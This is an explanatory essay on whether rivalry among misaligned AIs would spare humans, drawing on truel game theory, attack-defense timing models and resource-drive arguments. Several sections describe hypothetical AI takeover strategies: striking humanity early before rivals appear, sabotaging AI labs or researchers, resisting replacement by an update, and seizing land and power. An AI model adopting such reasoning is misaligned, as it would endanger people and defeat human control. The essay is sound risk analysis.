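# Would conflict among AI systems over resources leave humans unharmed?

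## The claim that AIs fighting each other would leave humans alone

Several powerful AI systems with different goals would probably compete for chips, electricity and land. Some people expect this rivalry to protect humans, because the AIs would be too busy with one another to bother with anyone weaker. The idea circulates mostly in internet forums, podcasts and talks. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), a student dissertation by Wu Jialin, gives a fairly full written version. Wu relies on reasoning and analogies, without data or a formal model, but spells out steps in the argument that most speakers skip.

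Wu starts from a scenario in which AIs have become strong enough to ignore human law and keep humans as slaves while humans are still useful. Once the AIs no longer need humans, they do nothing about famine and disease, and they eliminate anyone who gets in the way. Wu thinks the outcome would be much the same whether one AI rules or many, except that complete extermination is far less likely when there are many. One AI may block another's attempt to wipe out humanity because it believes that human extinction would help the other more than itself. An AI might also deal with its rivals before attacking humans, which would give people time to recover and secretly build up strength. Wu illustrates this with a Chinese proverb about a fisherman who profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam.

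The proverb fits Wu's scenario less well than it seems to. In the story behind it, a snipe pecks at an open clam, the clam shuts on its beak, neither will let go, and a passing fisherman takes both. The fisherman is stronger than either animal, and in *Strategies of the Warring States*, the ancient Chinese collection that tells the story, he stands for Qin, the most powerful state of the time. Humans in Wu's scenario are weaker than all the AIs fighting. The fight may create an opportunity, but it takes a further argument to show that the weakest party could use it.

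Wu's two reasons are also in some tension. An AI that blocks a rival's plan to exterminate humans does so because the plan would benefit the rival. If so, humans or the things they hold are valuable to AIs, and an AI that keeps them from its rivals may later want them for itself.

Among named people who have made similar claims more recently, Gil Mark, who leads generative AI products at LinkedIn, comes closest. In the podcast debate *Does AI Competition = AI Alignment?* (2025), he argued that competition among superintelligent AIs will turn out well for humanity. He thinks giving AIs acceptable goals becomes much easier if people build several at once and let them compete. The host, Liron Shapira, disagreed completely.

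Others defend the milder idea that AIs could keep one another in check. The investor Balaji Srinivasan, in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, expects a balance of power because many groups have built models of similar ability. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, he also predicts that everyone will have their own AI gods and "there'll be war of the gods". But he pictures humans fused with the AIs on each side, so they would be part of the fighting. The science fiction writer David Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, wants AIs diverse enough to hold one another accountable, with humans included as far as they are able. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this kind of arrangement to the checks and balances of the US constitution. Neither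 Srinivasan nor Brin relies on the AIs being distracted, and Brin thinks that every competitive system soon fails unless somebody regulates it.

The opposing view is that AIs would also compete for humans and the land, energy and matter they live on. In a discussion posted on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, said that an AI much smarter than humans and indifferent to them would want a world without humans taking up space, using resources and building other AIs to compete with it. Rivalry among AIs removes none of these motives. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a thousand AIs are no help if each cares about a slightly different strange end and none cares about people. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that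 AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues that if one of two chatbots is slightly more self-interested, it will take more data centers because they make it smarter. He says that evolution then sets in, the most competitive system wins, and "we will be left in the dust".

### Many powers or one

The hopeful claim applies only in a *multipolar outcome*, a future in which several AI systems with different goals hold comparable power and none can quickly defeat the rest. In a *unipolar outcome*, one AI system, or one group acting as a unit, which many writers call a singleton, has more power than everyone else combined. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) notes a big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being more powerful than everybody.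 A coalition of the others could still threaten an AI that is merely the strongest. Wu's definition also requires the situation to stay stable for a significant time, though not forever.

Which outcome occurs depends largely on how fast a leading AI can improve itself. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) proposes a rule of thumb that the leader escapes its rivals only if it can double its capability in much less time than they need to catch up. If the leader is six months ahead and each doubling takes one month, it becomes 64 times more capable before its closest rival begins. If a doubling takes a year, it gains a factor of only about 1.4. Beren leans weakly against such rapid improvement, partly because training a successor model seemed to take three to six months. Wu adds that a breakthrough does not immediately bring power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but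 the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. A rival needs only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the strength to dominate.

A multipolar outcome might contain a handful of AIs or trillions of them. Beren calls the small case an "AI-oligopoly" and thinks game theory can describe it directly, whereas a very large population would behave more like an economy or an ecosystem. Talk of AIs fighting each other usually assumes a handful. Each of five AIs can identify and target the other four, but it is much less clear what it would mean for one AI among trillions to deal with its rivals first.

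The goals of the AIs matter as much as their number. An *aligned AI* has goals that include human wellbeing in the way people intend, and a *misaligned AI* has goals that do not. The claim that fighting would keep AIs from harming humans is about misaligned AIs, since aligned ones would spare humans even without rivals. In a mixed population, humans could be safe because aligned AIs protect them. Beren argues that one rogue AI need not be a catastrophe if attack is not much easier than defense and enough of the other AIs are aligned, much as societies cope with a certain number of criminals.

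Competition might also change the AIs' goals. An AI that spends part of its effort on helping people will, other things equal, expand more slowly than one that spends none, so aligned AIs might drift from their values or lose ground. Beren's talk is more optimistic. It argues that competition produced friendship, fairness and anger at cheats in humans and other animals, because groups that cooperate beat individuals that do not, and that AIs might arrive at similar values. Hinton draws a more worrying lesson from the same history. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he traces human nastiness toward outsiders to competition between warring bands of chimps, and that he expects the race between AI companies to produce beings that are not nice to us. The two accounts are compatible, since evolution seems to have favored cooperation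 inside the group and harshness outside it. Beren lists roughly equal power among the conditions for cooperation. Humans surrounded by much stronger AIs would not meet that condition, so they could end up outside the group.

### Competition, conflict and resources

A *resource* is anything limited that an AI can use for its goals, such as chips, electricity, land, materials, money or human labor. AI systems can use a lot of electricity. The 2016 version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, ran on about 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. Wu estimates that it drew more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for its human opponent. Human labor is a resource as long as machines need people to maintain them. That need gives people some bargaining power, but in Wu's worst case it is also why the AIs enslave them.

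Two AIs are in *competition* when they seek the same limited resource, such as when both bid for the same power plant. *Conflict* is competition in which they damage or block each other in ways that harm both, such as by sabotaging each other's power plants. The claim that AIs fighting each other would leave humans alone depends on conflict. If the AIs only bid against each other, they can also keep bidding for what humans need, so humans face higher prices and the rivalry does not protect them.

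*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "conflict" more broadly. It applies the word to mixed-motive settings, where the parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed. Parties in such a setting are in conflict whenever they end up off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain unless another loses. Suppose two AIs want the same 100 megawatts, and a fight over it would destroy 20 and leave each with 40. An even split would give each 50. Both would prefer the split, so the fight is off the frontier and counts as conflict. The definition covers war and also the slow exhaustion of a shared fishery in which nobody attacks anybody. The paper acknowledges that others often use the word more narrowly.

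Under this definition, AIs can avoid conflict and still harm humans. Suppose that the 100 megawatts currently supply human cities. A division that gives each AI 50 and the cities nothing lies on the Pareto frontier, even if we count the humans as a party, because returning any power would leave one of the AIs worse off. It therefore doesn't count as conflict in the technical sense, even though the cities lose their power. An end to conflict among AIs might be good or bad for humans, depending on the terms.

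Hammond and colleagues point out that even aligned AIs can end up in conflict if they faithfully serve different people whose interests diverge.

### What "unharmed" could mean

People who disagree about the claim often have different outcomes in mind. "Unharmed" could mean that humans survive, that they keep what they now have, or that they keep control of their future.

Wu's argument from distraction is mainly about survival. It compares total extinction with outcomes short of it, so even a world of enslaved people would count in its favor. Wu also hopes that humans might regain some power, but gives much less argument for that. The critics apply a much higher standard. If Anyone Builds It asks whether a world of diverse AIs could permanently harbor "happy, healthy, free people". Brin and *All Watched Over* also focus mostly on human freedom and a human share in power, so on this point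 they are closer to the critics than to Wu.

Wu would therefore be right even if the only survivors were a small group on poor land that no AI had claimed yet, though almost everyone else would find that outcome disappointing. Showing only that humans would lose property or political control doesn't refute Wu's claim. But survival depends partly on property, because people who lose enough farmland, water and power will die, even if no AI sets out to kill them.

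### Five premises and two fallback hopes

The hopeful claim sounds like a single thought, but it rests on several assumptions that could fail separately.

1. **Rivals attack each other first, and go on doing so.** Another AI has to be a more urgent target than humanity. The rivalry also has to last, because a winner, or a stable truce, would free the strong to turn to other business.
2. **Humans hold little that the rivals want.** If human land, power plants or labor would help an AI against its rivals, the fight itself gives it a reason to take them.
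3. **Fighting diverts the strong from the weak.** *Diversion* is the effect by which effort spent on a rival is effort not spent on a weaker third party. It has to be large enough to matter, which is doubtful if an AI needs only a sliver of its capacity to harm humans.
4. **The fighting does not injure bystanders.** A *bystander* is a party that a fight harms or spares although it is not one of the main opponents. An article on the political website TomDispatch raises the possibility that super-intelligent machines fight one another and obliterate all human life in the process.
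5. **Rivals fight instead of agreeing at human expense.** The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* recalls colonizers from hostile nations who nevertheless coordinated to enslave native peoples.

The claim needs some of these more than others. If humans held nothing that any AI wanted, it would hardly matter whether fighting diverted the AIs, though people could still die in the crossfire. If humans do hold something valuable, the claim depends almost entirely on the diversion being strong and lasting. Stronger diversion also tends to put bystanders at more risk. A mild rivalry leaves the AIs plenty of spare capacity to use against humans, while an all-out war leaves less but is more likely to wreck the power grids, farms and climate that people rely on.

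Someone who doubts that fighting would distract AIs from humans could still argue that AIs might set up laws to protect themselves from one another, and that these laws might cover humans too. Wu imagines AIs and humans agreeing in advance to limit every system's power, with the other AIs punishing or even eliminating any that violates the limits. But this is Wu's best case, in which the AIs already want to help people. It is a bigger assumption that misaligned AIs would write such rules, include humans in them, and keep enforcing them.

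The other fallback is for humans to choose a side. In Wu's intermediate case, some AIs serve human interests and others do not, and people join the friendlier ones against the rest, even if those allies are not fully aligned. In Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin similarly calls for "white hat" AIs to fight the bad actors on our behalf. A reader who replied to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* expects partially aligned AIs to band together around their shared regard for humanity, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that if one AI in ten were good, the good ones might strike a deal that won people perhaps a tenth of the universe. But it denies that anyone can yet build AIs that care about people in the right way even a tenth of the time, which would leave humans with no suitable ally.

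## Why rivals might attack each other first, and for how long

The best formal support for the idea that strong rivals attack each other first comes from a puzzle called the *truel*, a gunfight among three people who each want to be the only survivor. The worst shot often has the best chance because the two better shots aim at each other.

### The three-way duel

*Problem to Ponder* (2010), from the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), gives a paintball version. The three players, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, hit their target 30, 50 and 100 percent of the time, respectively. They take turns in that order, firing one shot each, until only one is left.

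Cal never misses, so if all three are alive on his turn, he will eliminate whomever he aims at and then face a shot from the survivor. Ann would hit him 30 percent of the time and Ben 50 percent, so he aims at Ben. Ben can work out that Cal will eliminate him next if he fires at Ann or wastes his shot, so he has to aim at Cal.

Ann goes first. Suppose she misses on purpose. Ben then fires at Cal, and two things can happen:

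- **Ben hits (50 percent).** Ann and Ben fight a duel in which Ann fires first. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, gives the chance that the first shooter wins a duel as *x*/(*x* + *y* − *xy*), where *x* is the first shooter's accuracy and *y* the opponent's. For Ann this is 0.3/0.65, or about 46 percent.
- **Ben misses (50 percent).** Cal eliminates Ben, and Ann gets one shot at Cal. She wins 30 percent of the time. If she misses, Cal doesn't.

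Ann's overall chance is therefore 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.30, or about 38 percent. Ben has to hit Cal and then win the duel with Ann, which gives him 0.5 × 0.54, or 27 percent. Cal survives if Ben misses and then Ann misses, which gives him 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent.

Ann does worse if she actually tries to hit someone:

| Ann's first shot | Her chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| Misses on purpose | 38% |
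| Aims at Cal | 34% |
| Aims at Ben | 27% |

If she hits Cal, Ben gets the first shot in the duel that follows, and her chance drops to 23 percent. If she hits Ben, Cal eliminates her immediately.

In the argument about AI, humans are in Ann's position. Ben and Cal leave her alone because each is more dangerous to the other than she is, and she gains by staying out of their fight.

The result depends on the details, though. *The Good, the Bad and the Weird* (2013) quotes the statistician Frederick Mosteller's version, in which the perfect shot fires second and the 50 percent shot third. Ann should still miss on purpose, but now Cal eliminates Ben before Ben can fire. Ann survives 30 percent of the time and Cal 70 percent, so the strongest player is the favorite again.

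Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, analyze a version of the three-way duel in which chance decides who fires next. Each player aims at the stronger opponent, and no one can do better by being the only one to switch targets. Players with accuracies of 100, 80 and 50 percent then have survival chances of 29, 35 and 36 percent, so the less accurate a player is, the more likely it is to survive. Being weak helps against some pairs of opponents, but it isn't an advantage in general. Amengual and Toral also worked out who would win a league in which players of every accuracy meet in all possible threesomes. Perfect shots win most often when the firing order is random, while players who hit about 55 percent of the time do best when the weakest always fires first.

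Ann also has to be a decent shot. If she hits 1 percent of the time instead of 30, and everything else stays as in the paintball game, Ben and Cal still ignore her and fire at each other. But she survives only 1.5 percent of the time, because whoever wins then turns on her and she almost never hits. The truel gives the strong a good reason to fight each other first, but the weakest player's high chance of survival depends on being able to beat the winner. Humans facing much more capable AIs would probably be closer to the 1 percent case than to the original one.

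### What the truel assumes

The rules of the game also rule out several things that AIs might do.

*Each shot has one target.* A player who fires at Ann gives up a shot at someone more dangerous. An AI that can run many copies of itself may not face this choice. If Cal could hit both opponents in a single turn, Ann's chance in the paintball game would fall from 38 to 23 percent.

Amengual and Toral exclude alliances, but their figures show why the two best shots might want one. Suppose those two agree to fire at the weakest player first, while the weakest fires at the best. The best player's chance of winning rises from 29 to 43 percent and the second-best's from 35 to 48 percent, while the weakest's falls from 36 to 8.5 percent. The deal is hard to keep because the second-best player could raise its chance to 54 percent by breaking it and firing at the best. The weakest player's safety therefore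 depends partly on whether the two stronger players can trust each other.

The strongest rivals may not even need an explicit deal to hold off attacking each other. Suppose three players take turns shooting. The first hits 90 percent of the time, the second never misses, and the third hits 80 percent of the time. If all three pass in a row, the game ends and nobody wins. In the usual solution, the two best shots fire at each other, and the weakest wins 81 percent of the time. In another solution, the two best hold their fire at the start, so the weakest has to shoot at somebody. The weakest then wins only 8 percent of the time, and the perfect shot's chance of winning rises from 2 to 75 percent. All three players still act selfishly in this solution, and none has promised anything.

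One assumption is that the weakest player has nothing worth taking. Eliminating Ann early only removes a fairly small threat to Ben. If she were carrying his spare ammunition, he might well target her first. Humans have power plants, chip factories and land, so the assumption is unlikely to hold for them.

The example assumes that Ben and Cal can shoot at each other indefinitely without hitting Ann. But two AIs that attack each other's electricity supply could easily cut off a city that shares it.

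The players also have to want to eliminate each other. *Quantum two and three person duels* considers three perfect shots who would all rather survive, even if the others survive too. None of them wants to fire first, because the remaining opponent would then shoot whoever did. In the resulting standoff, nobody is distracted by fighting, and shooting an unarmed fourth person would be much less risky than shooting another gunman.

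Once one strong player is gone, the truel becomes a duel, and the remaining strong player's only target is Ann, the weakest. She loses this duel 54 percent of the time against Ben and 70 percent against Cal. Even in the example where she is the most likely of the three to survive, she is eliminated in 62 percent of games.

### When one AI can win outright

A fight between AIs protects humans for as long as it keeps the AIs busy, so it matters how quickly one of them could win. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, using two AIs that begin development at different times. Each goes through a *takeoff*, which ends once it acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defense. The leader then prepares an attack that would permanently disable the follower, and the follower tries to finish its defense in time.

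The result depends on three durations. *Attack time* is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack. *Defense time* is how long the follower needs to protect itself. *Lag time* is how far the follower started behind. The leader attacks after its takeoff plus the attack time. The follower is safe after the lag, its own takeoff and the defense time. The model assumes that takeoff takes equally long for both, so it drops out of the comparison, and the leader wins outright when

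attack time < lag time + defense time.

Suppose that an attack takes 30 days and a defense 15. If the follower is 10 days behind, its defense is ready on day 25, counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, so the attack on day 30 fails and the outcome is multipolar. If the follower is 20 days behind, its defense isn't ready until day 35. The leader disables the follower on day 30 and the outcome is unipolar, even though a defense takes half as long as an attack.

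Nobody could know these numbers exactly in advance. If each of the three durations follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three days, the chance of a single winner is about 17 percent when the lag averages 10 days and 83 percent when it averages 20. In their own example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose the lag is probably months while attack and defense take days. The chance of a single winner is then at least 92 percent.

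They also give reasons to think attacks might be faster than defenses. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, so the defender has to fix nearly all of them. This advantage may shrink or reverse when both sides invest heavily, because a defender with enough resources can find most of its own weaknesses. The lag would tend to be shorter if many projects were developing similar AIs, and longer if abilities improved in sudden jumps.

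Scarce resources can give two AIs something to fight over, but they can also make a single winner less likely. In another of their examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If a shortage makes both attack and defense take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the follower is ready after 126, in time to stop it. This assumes the lag stays the same. A shortage that hit the follower harder could help the leader.

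The simple version of the model makes eight assumptions:

- There are only two AIs.
- The leader may attack and the follower may defend, but not the other way around.
- Both act as soon as they can.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- An attack always succeeds against an unfinished defense and always fails against a finished one.
- There is only one round.
- Neither AI knows what the other has chosen to do.
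- They cannot avoid the fight by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions. If the leader can choose whether to attack, its decision depends on how bad failure would be. If it values victory at 100, leaving the follower alone at 60 and a failed attack at 40, it should attack when it thinks its chance of success is above one in three. If retaliation or lost trade makes failure worth 0, it needs a chance above 60 percent. They expect victory to be worth so much more than the alternatives that a leader would usually attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

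Letting the follower attack changes little, since the leader would probably strike before the follower was ready. It matters more if neither AI knows which is ahead, because each then has to worry that the other will attack first, and defending becomes more attractive. Extra rivals also make defending more attractive, since an attacker has to divide its effort and beat every one of them. An AI with an independent 80 percent chance of beating each of five rivals would beat all five only about a third of the time. Extra rivals might not help much if they all ran similar software with the same weakness.

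*The Polarity Problem* does not seem to have a published version that changes any of this. The Center for AI Safety's page about Cameron Kirk-Giannini's research fellowship lists the paper without a journal, although it names one for another paper he wrote with Goldstein.

The assumption about perfect defenses matters most for humans. In this model, the follower no longer has to guard against attacks once its defense is finished. In practice, AIs would probably have to keep updating their defenses, which would continue to take some of their effort. But the model gives no reason to expect a long war. It also leaves humans out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a fight between AIs and humans would be more like a conventional war, for which they recommend other models.

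### One winner or many?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a single winner in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition, an advantage sufficient "to enable complete world domination", and proposes a narrower one, which requires an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent. An AI that is ahead in most respects could fail this second test if its rivals had one good way to hurt it.

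Bostrom thinks an AI with such an advantage would be more likely than a human government to use it. As Wu summarizes the argument, people hold back partly because they are confused or uncertain, have limited ambitions and find it hard to coordinate, all of which might restrain an AI much less. An AI could also grow without the usual problems of a large organization, because its parts would share its goals and so would not waste resources on private interests or leak its secrets. Even a rival that found out how the leader had succeeded might need a long time to do the same.

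Bostrom also gives an example of how a modest lead could become decisive. An AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A leader that is six months ahead becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, three months before its closest rival reaches the crossover point. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree that this pattern of growth matters by itself, because in their model only the timing of attack and defense counts. But they acknowledge that their conclusion depends on treating every attack as a certain success or a certain failure. If a more capable attacker has a better chance of breaking through a finished defense, the lead in Bostrom's example is a serious problem for the follower.

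Wu gives several reasons to expect a standoff instead. The leader's progress might slow as further improvements become harder, which would let others catch up. Some rivals might develop in secret, and the leader can't disable rivals it doesn't know about. There could be many rivals if a basic self-improving AI turns out to be simple enough for a small team to build. The leader would also need time to turn its lead into control, as with the atomic bomb. Finally, Wu suggests that training may push different AIs toward similar abilities and habits, including a drive to avoid being switched off, so that they end up closely matched.

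These points show that a single winner is not guaranteed, but they are weaker evidence of how likely a standoff is. Some could even favor a single winner, since a secret project might surprise everyone and win. Beren goes further and thinks a world of many AIs is more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to expand and competitors are usually only slightly behind one another. This seems plausible while the AIs depend on the same chip factories and power grids, but less so if one of them found a way to improve itself dramatically on its existing hardware.

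Whether rival AIs attack each other first, and for how long, may matter less to humans than the dispute suggests. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person or institution rules it. Humans could be just as powerless among many competing AIs.

### Why rivals might strike early

An AI planning to take over has reason to wait, since it may grow stronger, but also to hurry, since more rivals may appear.

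An AI that waits to attack humanity may become more likely to win but face more rivals afterward, and a simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose that an AI has a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity today, and that this chance doubles every year. Suppose also that the number of AIs able to compete for control afterward, including this one, starts at one and grows by half every year. If each would be equally likely to win the final fight, the AI's chance of ending up in control is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of competitors. That is 1 percent today and 2.4 percent after three years (8 percent divided by about 3.4). Waiting three years more than doubles the AI's chance, and it should keep waiting until its chance of defeating humanity stops growing.

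With the two growth rates switched, the AI has a 3.4 percent chance of defeating humanity after three years, but it competes with seven others, so its overall chance is only about 0.4 percent. It would have done better to attack on the first day, when it had a 1 percent chance. An AI that improves slowly may therefore be the most tempted to attack right away, even though it will almost certainly fail. Humans might then see a series of clumsy attacks and have time to react before a more capable AI tried.

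This calculation counts against Wu's argument from distraction, because rivalry with other AIs gives each AI a reason to harm humans. The AIs here attack humans first and fight each other afterward, since waiting would give rivals time to arrive. Humans also build the new competitors, so an AI that wanted to slow this down might sabotage AI companies, attack their researchers, or stage a disaster that frightened governments into banning new systems.

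Even a new version of the same AI could be a rival. Developers replace their models often, and an update may change a model's goals. If the old version cares only about its own goals, it may see the replacement as a threat and try to act before the update. Knowing when a game will end also seems to make current language models more aggressive. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), every game that the players knew would last exactly 10 periods led to war. In games with more than two players, 51 of the 65 wars had more than one attacker. A short game in which attacking is one of a few listed moves is only weak evidence about what an AI would do with real power plants, but the result fits the general idea that deadlines encourage attacks.

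Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, extra rivals make an AI less likely to attack, mostly because it can build a defense that works against all of them, so defending becomes more worthwhile as rivals are added. In the calculation above, an AI has no defense and can avoid losing to a future rival only by winning first. A situation with many rivals could therefore be fairly calm if good defenses turn out to be available, and very dangerous if they don't.

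Governments may feel the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that advanced AI could make states fear that the balance of power is shifting. It also warns that leaders rushing to interpret huge amounts of AI-generated data could misjudge their chances in a war. People in those countries would be part of the fight.

Rivalry could still help humans if one AI came close to total victory, because every other AI would then have a reason to stop it, much as Ben has to fire at Cal. Those rivals might warn people about its plans or even fight alongside them. But they would do this only against a plan that also threatened the rivals themselves. An AI that took over some farmland or diverted a river might not worry them.

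### How long the distraction could last

In the example with the 10-day lag, the two AIs race until day 25, when the follower finishes its defense. With the 20-day lag, the race ends on day 30, when the leader wins. Either way, at least one AI is then free to turn to something else. People would have had less than a month to prepare, and probably would not have known the race was happening.

For the distraction to last decades, the AIs would have to be able to hurt one another badly but not defeat one another. They would also have to keep believing that the fight was worth the losses, and it isn't obvious why they would. If they know that none of them can defeat the others, they have little reason to keep attacking, though they may still have to guard against one another. Guarding could take up a lot of their resources, or very little if defense turns out to be easy.

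Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably be safer with many AIs than with one, partly because some of them might be aligned. But they consider persistent fighting the main danger of such a world, since humans could become civilian casualties. Wu's argument depends on the AIs continuing to fight, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope they mostly won't. Humans get some protection while the AIs are occupied with an undecided contest, but it ends if one AI wins, if the AIs' defenses hold against each other, or if they make peace.

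## What humans hold that competing AIs would want

An AI that has beaten its rivals, or made peace with them, could still turn on humans if it has a use for what they own. The usual argument is that it would, because more energy, matter and computing power help with almost any goal. An AI that felt no hatred toward people could still take these resources from them to pursue its own goals.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless their designers counteract this. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It would play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason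 to hurry, because resources it gets early can be used for longer and kept from others. The second benefit exists only if there are others, so competition gives the robot more reason to hurry. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways for the robot to get resources that somebody already owns.

In Yudkowsky's version, the one quoted most often, the AI may have no feelings about you, but your body contains atoms that it "can use for something else". Bensinger and Howe (2025) repeat the line in *The Problem*, when they set out the current position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They expect a misaligned superintelligence to use up the air, water, sunlight and food that people live on, and to remove people as possible competitors. Even if it ignored people, its building projects could make Earth uninhabitable,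 much as builders destroy the crabgrass on a construction site.

### Bodies, work, land and threats

Taken literally, the line about atoms is the weakest part of the argument. Eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms each weigh 400 million tonnes in total, less than a ten-trillionth of Earth's mass. An AI that needed carbon or iron could find far more in rock.

People's work might be worth more to an AI than their bodies. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a standard result in economics, shows that a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania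 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

The law of comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading. Freedonia might still gain more by seizing Sylvania, whose land might save it five hours instead of the one it saves by trading. The law also assumes that the Sylvanians would survive even if nobody bought their hot dogs. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate, and many were slaughtered for glue.

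A rough calculation suggests how human workers could end up in the same position. A person runs on about 100 watts. If crops turn 1 percent of sunlight into food, feeding that person takes 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that are 20 percent efficient would turn the same sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough for one or two high-end AI chips. An AI that cared only about output would keep the person as long as they did more useful work than the chips. Many people would meet that standard today, particularly in jobs that need hands, but fewer would as chips and robots improved.

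AIs would most plausibly want land and power supplies. Even an AI that planned to move into space would have to start on Earth, where the mines, chip factories and power plants are. People own nearly all of these facilities and use most of the good land nearby for farms and cities.

Finally, humans are a possible threat to an AI because they can build more AIs. This threat should be smaller for an AI that already has rivals. If an AI has no rivals, one equal competitor would cut its chance of ending up in control from 100 to 50 percent. If it already has four equal rivals, one more would cut its chance only from 20 to about 17 percent. Rivalry therefore weakens one reason for attacking humans, even if it doesn't affect the others.

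### Would it be cheap to leave humans alone?

Humans use very little energy compared with what the Sun provides:

| | Average power (terawatts) | Compared with sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.8 | 1 part in 200,000 |
| All human energy use | 18 | 1 part in 10,000 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 1 |
| The Sun's total output | 385 trillion | 2.2 billion times as much |

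Some effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, conclude that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

Yudkowsky first calculates how much sunlight an AI would give up by sparing Earth. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and leaves a hole so that light can still reach Earth. Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometers and is 150 million kilometers from the Sun, so the hole takes up (6,400 / 300 million)² of the shell, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault can afford to give you $77, but he won't do it just because you want it. He also won't buy a cookie from you for $77, because he can get one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that doesn't care about people likewise won't give up even a tiny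 part of its sunlight to keep them alive.

The hole might take more resources than this, because Earth moves and the collectors would have to keep getting out of its way. A permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit would take up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the shell, equivalent to around $7 million of Arnault's money.

Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't keep people alive just because doing so took little energy. But when so little is needed, a very weak motive could be enough. An AI willing to spend a millionth of its energy on keeping people alive would have about 2,000 times what the smaller hole requires. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build in even that much concern. He adds that if Arnault spent his fortune $77 at a time on random things, he would run out long before he reached most of them. But AIs that learn from human writing don't get their goals at random from everything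 possible, so a slight concern for people seems more plausible than this comparison suggests.

A more serious problem is that sparing Earth would require a much larger sacrifice early on. An AI that can build a shell around the Sun would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, but one that still depends on Earth's mines and power plants would lose a lot by leaving them to humans. It might also overheat the planet before it outgrew that dependence. If AIs ran on nuclear power and produced as much heat as 1 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, roughly 100 times what humans use now, the planet would warm by about 0.7°C. At 10 percent, it would warm by about 7°C. If their energy use started at today's human level and doubled every month, they would reach 10 percent in ten months. No industry has ever grown that fast, but growth would have to be close to that rate for Earth to become uninhabitable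 within months, as Bensinger and Howe think it could.

### AIs that might not bother

Another reply is that AIs would gain little by defeating anyone as weak as humans. Jeff Bezos, for example, doesn't rob minimum-wage workers to keep them from threatening his position. Wars are wasteful, and even a strong attacker can lose. AIs that were much better workers than people could get very rich by selling their labor, and they might want to keep property laws because those laws would also protect them from one another.

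The argument that humans are too weak to threaten AIs works well against the idea that AIs would attack people out of fear. It works less well for resources, because the same weakness would make humans easy to rob. Humanity as a whole owns cities, farmland and power grids that AIs might want, whereas Jeff Bezos has no use for most of what a minimum-wage worker owns. AIs would leave these alone if seizing them took more resources than it gained, but seizing them would become easier as the gap in power grew.

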